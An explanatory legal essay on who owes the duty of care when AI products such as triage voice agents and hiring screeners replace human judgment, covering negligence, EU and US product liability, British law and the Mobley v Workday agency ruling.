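# Who holds the duty of care when AI products take over human judgment

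## What a duty of care is and where it sat when people did the work

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm particular people. Drivers owe one to other road users, and hospitals owe one to their patients. Meeting this duty takes judgment, which until recently came from people. Nurses on telephone lines decided which callers needed an ambulance, content moderators decided whether threatening posts stayed up, and software engineers checked each other's changes for dangerous mistakes before release. AI products now make many of these decisions, or influence what the person making them sees. For example, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the institute is extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina locations.

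When an AI product gets a case badly wrong, responsibility could fall on the company that trained the underlying model, the company that turned the model into a product, the organisation that put the product to work, or the professional, if there still is one, who signs off on the output. Courts have decided very few cases of this kind, and the existing rules developed around human workers. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, a lawyer who sat on the expert group, the statement's overall conclusion is that those rules can deal with such harms.

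### Negligence, step by step

Negligence is the part of civil law that lets people sue over harm caused by someone's carelessness. A claimant has to prove four things. In the Superior Court of Pennsylvania's judgment in *Shannon v. McNulty*, Orie Melvin (1998) listed them for medical cases: the provider owed the patient a duty, the provider breached it, the breach was the proximate cause of the harm or a substantial factor in it, and the patient suffered damage as a direct result.

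An English case shows why it helps to treat the steps separately. In May 2010 Michael Darnley, aged 26, went to a Croydon emergency department after a blow to the head. The receptionist told him he would wait up to four or five hours, but a triage nurse, who sorts patients by urgency, would have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes, collapsed within the hour and suffered permanent brain damage. The trial judge and a majority of the Court of Appeal rejected his claim. The majority thought it unfair to impose a duty of care on clerical staff for information about waiting times. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust*, in a judgment by Lloyd-Jones (2018).

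Lloyd-Jones held that the case raised no new question of duty. Whoever runs an emergency department owes a duty of care to people who come in ill or injured, so the hospital trust owed that duty whether a doctor or a clerk gave out the misleading information. The clerk's role mattered to breach, which the court judged by the standard of an averagely competent and well-informed emergency receptionist. Both receptionists working that evening knew that head injuries went to the triage nurse. On causation, the court relied on the trial judge's findings that Darnley would have stayed if he had known about the 30 minutes, that earlier surgery would have brought him close to a full recovery, and that the hospital could have foreseen that a man facing a five-hour wait might leave. The court sent the case back for a judge to assess damages for the brain injury.

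So the organisation owed the duty of care, and the standard of care depended on the task. On that reasoning, the organisation still owes the duty when it changes who staffs the front desk, and the dispute is over whether it breached that duty.

Employers are also liable for their employees' carelessness, even when the employer did nothing wrong. This is the typical form of vicarious liability, in which one person is legally responsible for a wrong that another committed. The Pennsylvania case concerned the kind of work at issue here. Sheena Shannon, five months pregnant and in pain, called her health plan's nurse line on three consecutive days in October 1992 and mentioned twice that her own doctor was not responding. The first two times, a nurse told her to call that doctor again. The third time, one of the plan's orthopaedic physicians sent her to have her back examined at a hospital an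 hour away, and she drove past three other hospitals to reach it. She gave birth that night, and the baby lived two days.

The trial judge threw out the claim against the plan, HealthAmerica. Orie Melvin's court reinstated it on two grounds. First, HealthAmerica had undertaken to give medical advice by telephone through nurses it employed, so it had to do that with reasonable care. Second, it had its own duty to oversee the advice. This is one of several duties that Pennsylvania courts class as non-delegable, meaning that an organisation still owes them after giving the work to someone else. The court ordered a new trial because a jury could hold the plan liable, but it did not decide whether the nurses were careless.

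Vicarious liability requires a human wrongdoer. As Whittaker explains the taskforce's position, an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. An employer remains liable when a member of staff acts wrongfully while using AI. If AI replaces the member of staff, the employer is not vicariously liable, though it may be liable on other grounds.

### What stood behind the nurse's judgment

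Callers had the protection of legal rules as well as the nurse's good sense. The California Health and Safety Code, in the *2023 California Code*, requires a full-service health plan with a telephone advice line to staff it with licensed nurses, physicians or physician assistants, and to have a physician on call whenever it advertises the service as open. Unlicensed staff may ask a caller questions on a licensed colleague's behalf, but they may not use the answers to assess the caller or decide when the caller needs to be seen. The service must keep records for five years, including transcripts of the advice. Under section 4999 and the following sections of the California Business and Professions Code, the boards that license the professionals also enforce the rules on telephone advice, so a board that hears about bad advice can act against the licence of whoever gave it.

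These provisions are worded for calls answered by people. They define telephone medical advice as a communication between a patient and a health care professional, and the ban on unlicensed assessment applies to "staff members". An AI voice agent that asks about symptoms and routes the call does very nearly what the ban describes, but the 2023 wording does not settle whether the ban covers software.

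Nurses also often relied on written protocols. In *Pedi Phone Case*, published by CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, an interviewee describes a shift over 25 to 30 years towards call centres and nurses who follow standard questions, because no one remembers every question they ought to ask. Investigators can also judge a nurse's conduct against a protocol. In one case before New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner (HDC), a man had mentioned intermittent chest pain to a nurse a few days before doctors diagnosed a heart attack. The health service said its guidelines called for a heart tracing and a conversation with the on-call doctor.

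The individual could lose a great deal. In CRICO's *Boy 9 Dies After Offhours Call to NP for Flu Symptoms*, the parents sued the nurse practitioner who had taken the call, and the case settled for a sum "in the high range", according to CRICO. The boy had a complication of diabetes that can look like flu, but CRICO's reviewers thought the bleeding and extreme lethargy should have revealed it.

### Moderators and code reviewers

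The nurse is the strongest case of a duty of care, and the content moderator is a weaker one. A moderator works for a platform or its contractor and applies the platform's rules to what users post. If a moderator wrongly leaves up a threat and somebody gets hurt, the victim has usually had little or no private claim. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars most suits that treat a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. Britain regulates content platforms, but that regulation is different from a duty to a victim. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the organisation is responsible for compliance and acts through employees who are responsible to it. The regulator could demand care from the employer, and the employer could demand it from the moderator, but the affected user mostly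 could not.

In code review, an engineer reads a colleague's change and approves it or sends it back. In most places, the reviewer has no professional licence that could be revoked. The reviewer owes the employer careful work under an employment contract, and the employer owes customers working software on whatever terms they signed. Faulty code that injures someone can still support an ordinary negligence claim. But most bad code causes only financial loss, and the contract usually determines who bears it.

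The question of who inherits the duty therefore differs from job to job. A hospital that automates triage has a heavy duty of care to account for, but a platform that automates moderation may have had almost none towards the people its mistakes hurt.

### The chain behind an AI product

An AI product involves a longer chain of parties than a nurse and her employer. The model developer trains a general-purpose AI model and sells access to it. The application developer builds a product for a particular task on top of that model. "Maker" refers to both where the difference does not matter. The deployer, as the EU's AI Act uses the term, is the organisation that uses the product on its patients, customers, users or code. A professional user, such as a clinician or an engineer, may work with the output, and the affected person bears its consequences. Upstream means towards the model developer,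 and downstream means towards the affected person.

Real chains include more companies. Telecompaper's *Wavenet launches new AI Receptionist for GP practices* describes a product for British family doctors. Wavenet sells it, InTouchNow.AI powers it, and it runs on Wavenet's telephone system over a network run by Gamma. The practice that buys it is the deployer and may never deal with most of these companies.

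Reed and colleagues point out that model developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how people will use them, while the organisation using the product understands the setting but may not know the failure modes. Some of these gaps come from commercial secrecy and some from ignorance, since a company can build in a risk without noticing. Some risks arise only when one company's component is combined with another's, so neither company had anything to disclose. They conclude that putting the whole burden on any one party makes it answer for things it could neither know nor control. Their argument is about regulation and applies only partly to negligence, because a hospital has always had to answer for some things it did not know but ought to have found out.

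### How much of the judgment the product takes

If a person sees a product's output and then makes the decision, the product advises. If the product determines which cases a person sees, it filters. If its output takes effect without any human step in between, it decides.

Wavenet's AI receptionist advises staff by answering the call, working through triage questions and passing the answers to them for review. Reed and colleagues hold that responsibility does not shift in such a case, because a human makes the final decision, at least in theory. They add that staff may drift into rubber-stamping, and that the organisation has to guard against this through training and procedure. Staff also lose the chance to hear the caller's voice and choose the follow-up questions. But the reviewer can still lose a licence or be sued, and Whittaker notes that a professional who fails to check AI output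 properly may be negligent on ordinary principles.

Duke's voice agent is closer to a filter. Hughes reports that the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds in the pilot, though some of the other callers may well reach a nurse later. If the filter wrongly holds back a dangerous call, no nurse made the mistake, so there is no one to question about that call and retraining the nurses on shift would achieve nothing. Whoever decided which calls go where did so by choosing a product or setting a rule for every caller, perhaps months earlier.

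When a product makes the decision, there is no individual to discipline or sue over the decision itself. A clinic can retrain a nurse within a week, but to change how a product responds to chest pain, it will often have to ask the application developer, who may in turn depend on the model developer. Asking the product for its reasons is of limited help, because a language model will give a plausible explanation that, Reed and colleagues warn, has no necessary connection with the truth. This is why people worry about a responsibility gap, in which harm was done but no person or company can fairly or practically be held responsible for it.

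Human witnesses may not remember what they said. At Darnley's trial, nobody could establish which of two receptionists had spoken to him, and neither remembered the conversation, so they could describe only their usual practice. Because an AI product can record every word, automation may well make it easier to establish what a caller was told, but harder to establish why they were told it.

### The clinic

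Suppose a clinic replaces the registered nurse on its telephone triage line with an AI product. The clinic bought the product from an application developer, which built it on a general-purpose model supplied by a model developer. A patient calls with chest pain. The product asks some questions and tells the patient to stay at home. No clinician hears the call. The patient is having a heart attack and survives, but with lasting heart damage that prompt treatment would largely have prevented.

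Good practice for callers with chest pain is fairly clear. The University of Toledo's heart clinic instructs its staff to keep any caller with active chest pain on the line until someone with the caller can ring 911. If the caller is alone, a colleague rings 911 on a second line while the first staff member stays on with the caller until help arrives. Human triage has also fallen short of this standard. Relias Media's *Heart attack and triage* reports a Florida case in which a triage nurse told a diabetic man with classic heart attack symptoms to wait for his name to be called. He had a massive heart attack in the waiting area and died 11 months later. The claim against the hospital and his cardiologist settled for $1.25 million.

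The clinic's patient can easily establish a duty of care. Lloyd-Jones relied on an earlier case, *Kent v Griffiths*, in which the London Ambulance Service took on a duty of care when it accepted an emergency call. A clinic that invites its patients to ring for advice is in much the same position. The damage is clear, and on these facts so is the link between the advice and the injury. Breach is harder to prove. If a nurse had given the advice, the patient would have compared it with the protocol, and the clinic would have paid damages as her employer. Because no employee gave the advice, the patient has to find carelessness in the clinic's choice of product, its decision to have no clinician listening, the application developer's testing, or the model developer's failure to pass on something it knew.

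According to Whittaker, the taskforce reads English law as making a careless user of AI a likely defendant, along with the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is an unlikely defendant in most circumstances, at least for uses that it could not foresee or that had too little testing. Each of these claims depends on a choice that somebody made before the patient phoned, and companies the patient has never heard of hold much of the evidence about those choices.

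## The case that the maker should answer as a manufacturer

It is easier for the clinic's patient to claim under product liability than to find somebody who was careless. A company that sells a defective product has to pay for the injuries it causes, often even if the company took every reasonable care, so the dispute is about the product rather than the people who built it. Whether this rule should cover an AI triage product depends on whether the reasons for the rule apply to it and whether "defective" can have a definite meaning for a product that is right nearly every time.

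### Control, knowledge and cost

The best-known argument for holding manufacturers responsible for injuries from their products comes from *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), in which a bottle had exploded in a California waitress's hand. The state's Supreme Court upheld her award on the ground of negligence, but Justice Roger Traynor wrote separately that she should not have needed to prove negligence. He argued that a manufacturer can anticipate some hazards and guard against the return of others, while the public cannot. He added that a manufacturer can insure against the injuries and spread the cost over everyone who buys the product, while the same cost may ruin the injured person. The court adopted this rule, known as strict liability, for manufacturers in 1963.

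Traynor's reasons apply fairly well to the triage line. The application developer decides what the product asks and what happens when a caller mentions chest pain. The clinic can change these only through whatever settings the developer offers. The developer is also better placed to notice a pattern. Suppose 400 clinics use the product, each takes 50 chest-pain calls a month, and the product mishandles one such call in a thousand. A single clinic sees the error about once in 20 months and may well dismiss it as bad luck. Across all 400 clinics, the error happens about 20 times a month, and one correction fixes it for all of them.

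The maker can also spread the cost of injuries across every call its product answers. If one mishandled call in ten leads to an injury worth €200,000, the expected harm is €20 for each chest-pain call. If one call in 50 is about chest pain, the average is 40 cents for every call. A maker that has to pay for these injuries can add 40 cents to its price, and it gains 20 cents a call if it halves the error rate. If nobody else pays, two patients a month bear a loss of €200,000 each.

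European legislators relied on the same reasoning. The explanatory recitals of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the European Union's new law on defective products, describe liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. The argument is also used in political debate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, compared harmful AI in October to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house.

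### What the maker cannot know

The maker's wide view depends on other people's reports. If a caller stays at home, has a heart attack and ends up in a hospital, the application developer may never hear of it unless the clinic finds out and passes it on. Unlike the developer, the clinic also knows how long ambulances take, which languages its callers speak, and whether a nurse is free to take over a difficult call. A product that is safe with a nurse in the next room may be dangerous at a clinic that has dismissed its nurses.

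The objection is stronger for the model developer. Customers may use the same model to draft wedding speeches and to question patients, and its developer cannot test it for every use they will find. Whittaker's summary of the English taskforce statement reflects this by treating the developer of a general-purpose model as an unlikely defendant in most circumstances.

Product law already has a rule for components that can go into many products. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law, holds the seller of a component liable if the component is itself defective, or if the seller took a substantial part in building it into a product and that integration caused the defect. A steel mill, for example, is not liable for every badly designed ladder made from its steel. If a model loses track of its instructions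 in long conversations, it will do so in any product, and only its developer can fix that. But a model is not defective merely because it lacks information about local ambulance delays. The company that sold it for triage should have dealt with that gap.

The case for shifting the cost to the maker is therefore strong against an application developer, which picked one use and sold the product for it. It is strong against a model developer only where the failure would appear across many uses, or where the developer helped to build or promote the triage product. Spreading the cost also requires an insurer willing to cover it. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's commentary from June 2026, reports that insurers are already charging more to cover the new European liability and tightening their conditions.

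### Defects in a product that is usually right

The *Restatement* sorts defects into three kinds, and a model with a small error rate fits each of them awkwardly.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a flaw in the glass of one bottle. Copies of software are identical, so the category covers little beyond a corrupted file or an update that reached some customers with a safety rule missing. One bad answer among 999 good ones does not depart from the design, because the same model and settings produced them all. This is the reply to a patient who argues that every answer is a separate unit and that hers was the flawed bottle.

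An English court has accepted an argument close to the patient's in a case about infected blood. The claimants in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001) had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when doctors knew that some bags carried the virus but, at first, had no test to tell which. Mr Justice Burton held that the infected bags were defective, because the public was entitled to expect clean blood and did not know of the risk. He also rejected the defence that science could not have discovered the defect, because the risk was known even though the infected bags could not be identified. Everyone who builds on language models likewise knows that they make mistakes but cannot predict which call will produce the next one. On Burton's reasoning, the maker would be liable for each mistake. However, later English judges have been less receptive to his approach, and a language model's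 answer is not a separate object in the way a bag of blood is.

A design defect affects every copy of a product, and American courts use two tests to identify one. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided enough harm to justify its cost. California has accepted either test since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

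Because ordinary callers have few settled expectations about how a voice agent works, the consumer-expectation test is unpredictable for subtle errors. The test works better for the clinic's patient, since anyone who calls a medical line expects chest pain to be taken seriously.

On the earlier figures, mishandled calls cause €20 of expected harm per chest-pain call. Suppose that passing all chest-pain calls to a nurse would cost €10 a call and prevent nine-tenths of the errors. The change would prevent €18 of harm for €10, so a design without it fails the risk-utility test. If the nurse cost €25 a call, the same design would pass, and a patient who received the same bad advice would lose on this test. The test therefore allows some errors in a useful product. If the nurse has to sit in the clinic, the maker can supply only part of the safer design.

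The third kind of defect is a failure to warn, which makes a maker liable when a reasonable warning or instruction would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A notice that the product "can make mistakes" is nearly useless, but if the maker knows that the product underrates heart attacks in diabetic callers, a specific warning lets the clinic send those callers to a nurse. American law often allows the maker of a drug or medical device to warn the clinician instead of the patient, but there is no clinician on the clinic's phone line.

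### The European directive

The European Union directive replaces these categories with a single test. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive also defines software as a product, and its recitals state that this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, so the directive covers the triage product.

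A maker may still argue that "stay at home" is only bad advice and so falls outside the rules. According to the European Union's recitals, information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of an e-book. The EU's Court of Justice drew a similar line under the old law in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The better view is that a triage product does more than carry information, because it questions the caller, weighs the answers and directs the call. The recitals support this view by describing software as able to cause damage "through its execution". No court has yet ruled on this question under the new directive.

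The application developer counts as a manufacturer. The model developer can be liable too, because the European Union rules cover the manufacturer of a defective component that another company has built into its product, and a component may be intangible. The model developer is not liable if it proves that the defect was due to the design of the finished product or to the application developer's instructions. It can therefore make the argument about general-purpose models in court, but it must prove it. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, so an application developer that builds on a model released that way is solely liable for the model's defects.

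A clinic can also become a manufacturer if it develops its own triage tool, presents itself as the maker by putting its name on somebody else's, or substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it into service. Using AI alone is probably not enough. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT. The adviser remains liable for mistakes in the letters, but under the ordinary rules.

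**What makes the product defective.** A court has to consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it and what its users need. Under the European Union's recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable, such as a lapse of concentration, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A recorded message that the line is "not for emergencies" would therefore not excuse the maker, because frightened people will ring it with chest pain anyway. If a product exists to prevent harm, like the smoke alarm in the recitals' example, its failure to do so counts towards a finding of defect. A triage line is partly such a product, since much of its purpose is to catch the dangerous call. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm caused by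 that behaviour.

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the product left their hands. The European Union directive removes this defence for defects caused by software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, if the cause was within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so it may never lose control of a hosted triage product. If the model developer releases a new version and the product then starts to misjudge chest pain, the application developer that accepted the new version is responsible for the result.

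The maker's continuing control also weakens the "development risk" defence, which protects a maker if the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That knowledge includes whatever anyone learns while that control lasts. The European Union directive lets countries that already deny makers this defence continue to do so, but any new exclusion must be proportionate, limited to specific categories of product and justified by the public interest. According to Jones Day, Finland's draft law continues to exclude the defence, as the country has long done, while Germany and Sweden proposed to keep it.

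**Proof.** The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the European Union directive makes this considerably easier. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the maker fails to comply. The court also presumes a defect if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle, which is what injured the waitress in California. A missed heart attack is less clear-cut, since the maker will reply that the symptoms were ambiguous.

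The most useful presumption for an AI case applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The European Union's recitals list machine learning as a source of such complexity and do not require the claimant to explain how the system's characteristics make proof hard. The maker may rebut any of these presumptions. How much they help claimants will vary. Jones Day reports that Sweden reads them as a de facto reversal of the burden of proof, which the legislators apparently did not intend.

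**Contracts and other wrongdoers.** Under the European Union directive, no contract can limit or exclude a maker's liability to the injured person, so a liability cap agreed with the clinic does not affect the patient's claim. The clinic's carelessness does not reduce what the maker owes her, although her own fault may. If both developers are liable, she can recover the full sum from either and leave them to divide it. These rules closely follow the argument for placing the duty upstream, because the patient does not have to work out who in the chain knew what.

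Under the European Union directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. Pure financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The directive therefore covers the clinic's patient, but generally not a user whom a moderation product wrongly bans or a company that loses a week's sales to a bug that an AI code reviewer approved.

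### The start date, and the countries that are ready

The European Union's new rules cover products launched from 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products launched after that date, and the old directive continues only for products launched before it, so neither law would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the wording to "after 8 December", and the correction appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 7 May 2026.

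A triage product already on sale stays under the old rules unless it is substantially modified. Under the European Union's recitals, a substantial modification counts as a new launch, even if it comes through an update or an AI system's continuous learning. Swapping the underlying model might qualify if it creates a new hazard or raises the risk in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment.

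Countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many will be late. A late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany has since finished. Januschewsky reports that the Bundestag voted on 8 October and the law was published on 27 October, and that Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill in November that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

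The delay matters to claimants because a directive binds governments and does not by itself let one private party sue another. An Austrian patient hurt by a product launched on 10 December may have to rely on the old national law or sue the Austrian state for the delay. Courts will read the old law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

This directive is also easily confused with the AI liability directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want to revive the proposal, while Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, says the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the AI Act regulates companies and does not award damages, so it does little for an injured patient.

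### The United States

American courts have long separated products from ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after using an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which ones to eat, and a federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. The judges contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software might also be a product when it fails to do what its designers intended.

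The first prominent ruling on a chatbot relied on that distinction. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion chatbot Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer took his own life in February 2024. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, based on the allegation that Google took a substantial part in building its technology into the service. Her decision on that claim is the closest American courts have come to holding the company behind a model liable as a component maker.

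The ruling only allowed the claims to go forward. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury considered whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Her distinction between an app's design and its words would also be hard to apply to triage. A missing rule that sends chest pain to the emergency services is a defect in the app, but the advice to stay at home consists of words, which the patient would have to trace back to the design.

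*Raine v. OpenAI* raises the same issue in a California state court. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued that August. They claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that it lacked adequate warnings, and that OpenAI was negligent. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said he had used it in breach of its terms. At the start of 2026, the case was pending and the court had not ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product. If a court decides that it is, California's choice of tests for design defects would help the parents, because OpenAI might then have to justify the design.

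Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would settle the point by statute. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. A deployer that substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it would be liable as a developer, which is close to the European position. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

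### Britain

British law is roughly where EU law was before the reform. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it defines a product as goods or electricity, including goods that form part of something else. The Act therefore covers software inside a heart monitor as part of the monitor, but probably doesn't cover software that a clinic uses over the internet. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a Court of Appeal judge said that a disk carrying a program counts as goods but the program by itself does not. That was a contract case, and no appeal court has settled the issue under the 1987 Act.

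The Law Commission, which advises on reform in England and Wales, took on a review of product liability in 2025 that includes digital products and AI. Any change it recommends would need an Act of Parliament. But Northern Ireland has to implement the EU directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A patient in Belfast could then have a strict liability claim against the maker of a cloud-based triage product, while a patient in Birmingham who received the same advice from it would have to prove negligence.

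### The nurse, the better product and the public

A court that applies any of these laws to triage needs a standard for judging the product, and that standard used to be a competent person. In negligence, the court considers what a competent nurse would have done on the call, just as the judges in *Darnley* considered what a competent receptionist would have done. Under product law, the court assesses the design, and it can reach a different result.

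Suppose that out of 1,000 callers with heart attacks, nurses wrongly keep 80 at home and the product wrongly keeps 50. The product is safer overall. But suppose ten of its 50 had classic symptoms that any competent nurse would have recognised. If a nurse had kept one of those ten at home, her employer would have lost in court. The maker can reply that its product makes 30 fewer of these mistakes per 1,000 callers, and that making it pay for the ten will discourage clinics from buying something better than what they had.

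Ryan Abbott, a law professor, made a version of this reply in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). He proposed that when a computer takes over a person's job and the maker shows that it is safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge its mistakes under negligence. He thought strict liability puts the safer machine at a disadvantage against the person it replaces. But an average doesn't show whether the maker could have prevented the ten. A fixed rule for classic symptoms might have caught nearly all of them without giving up any of the 30.

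The maker also does not have to match the best product on the market, since under the European Union directive a product is not defective solely because a better one exists or comes later. But a rival product that catches the ten is still useful evidence of what was feasible, and in an American court it may serve as the alternative design the claimant needs.

The European test requires the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Under the European Union's recitals, this is an objective standard, so neither the patient's own hopes nor an opinion poll would settle it. The test does not mention the trained nurse, but she is the best available evidence of what the public may expect when a product replaces her on the same telephone number. On that reading, the maker should answer for the ten, whatever the product's average performance. It should not answer for every one of the other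 40, because the public was never entitled to a nurse who could recognise a heart attack with no recognisable symptoms.

The comparison with a nurse will weaken over time. If products come to catch cases that nurses always missed, people will begin to rely on that and will be entitled to expect more. The comparison also works only for a product with a particular job. No person has ever done all the work that a general-purpose model does, so a court deciding whether the model itself is defective has no trained person to compare it with.

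## The case that the maker should answer as whoever does the job

Under product liability, the injured person has to show that the product was defective. Another argument is that if a company's product does work that a nurse or a recruiter used to do, the company takes on the legal duties that came with that work, whether or not the product is defective. A court would then judge the work by the standard that applied to the person who did it before.

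This would make the clinic patient's case much simpler. In the earlier example, the product wrongly kept 50 of 1,000 callers with heart attacks at home, including ten whom any competent nurse would have sent to hospital. Under product liability, each of those ten has to argue about alternative designs or what the public may expect. If the maker stands in the nurse's place, each has to prove only that a competent nurse would have acted on what the caller said. The product's better average is no defence, just as a nurse's good record does not excuse a call she got badly wrong. The other 40 lose, because a competent nurse would have missed them too.

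American negligence law already has a rule close to this. Under section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a company that takes over a duty its customer owes to other people can be liable to those people if it performs the duty carelessly. A company that contracts to run a clinic's triage line fits this description fairly well. But the patient still has to show carelessness, and a court would have to accept that an AI's advice counts as careless if no competent nurse would give it.

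The argument also covers harms that product law leaves out, such as discrimination, which does not by itself trigger liability under the European directive. An employer must not discriminate when it screens applicants, and a company that takes over the screening would be bound by the same ban. The leading case on the argument concerns this situation.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, a finance degree and experience in IT support and customer service. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, includes some of his examples. Hewlett Packard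 Enterprise rejected him for a job whose qualifications, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there. Another time he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection by 1:50 a.m.

In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. He relied on federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability. These laws apply to employers, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the laws did not apply to it.

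Judge Rita Lin rejected that reply in July 2024. On the facts Mobley alleged, employers had handed Workday a traditional part of their job, rejecting some candidates and advancing others to interview. Lin found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes handing that job to a person from handing it to software. Earlier courts had looked only at which function the employer delegated. One of them held a benefits administrator liable as an employer's agent for using mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women. Under Workday's argument, Lin wrote, that administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that did the same calculations.

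She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the employers knowing. The lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Lin concluded that it seems nobody would be liable for that discrimination unless the vendor counts as an agent.

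Most software falls outside the rule. If an employer sorts its applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same goes for the email provider that delivers the rejections. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did take part in the decision.

Lin dismissed other parts of the case. She ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself, and that he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. His surviving federal claims were for disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, regardless of intent.

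A judge has to assume at this stage that the claimant's allegations are true, but employers may describe their hiring differently. Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) doubts that most employers would agree that they delegate rejections at all. It adds that the 1:50 a.m. email might have come from a simple minimum requirement that the employer set itself. If so, Workday's software did little more than the spreadsheet.

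In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had argued that its software does not recommend or screen out anyone. In her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Lin pointed to Workday's own account of a feature that rates each applicant's match with a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She held that the applicants had enough in common because they all said the same recommendation system had made them compete on unequal terms. The order only allowed the court to notify people who might want to join. According to Law and the Workplace (2025), Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its tools in the period. The group could in theory have run to hundreds of millions, but just over 15,000 people have joined.

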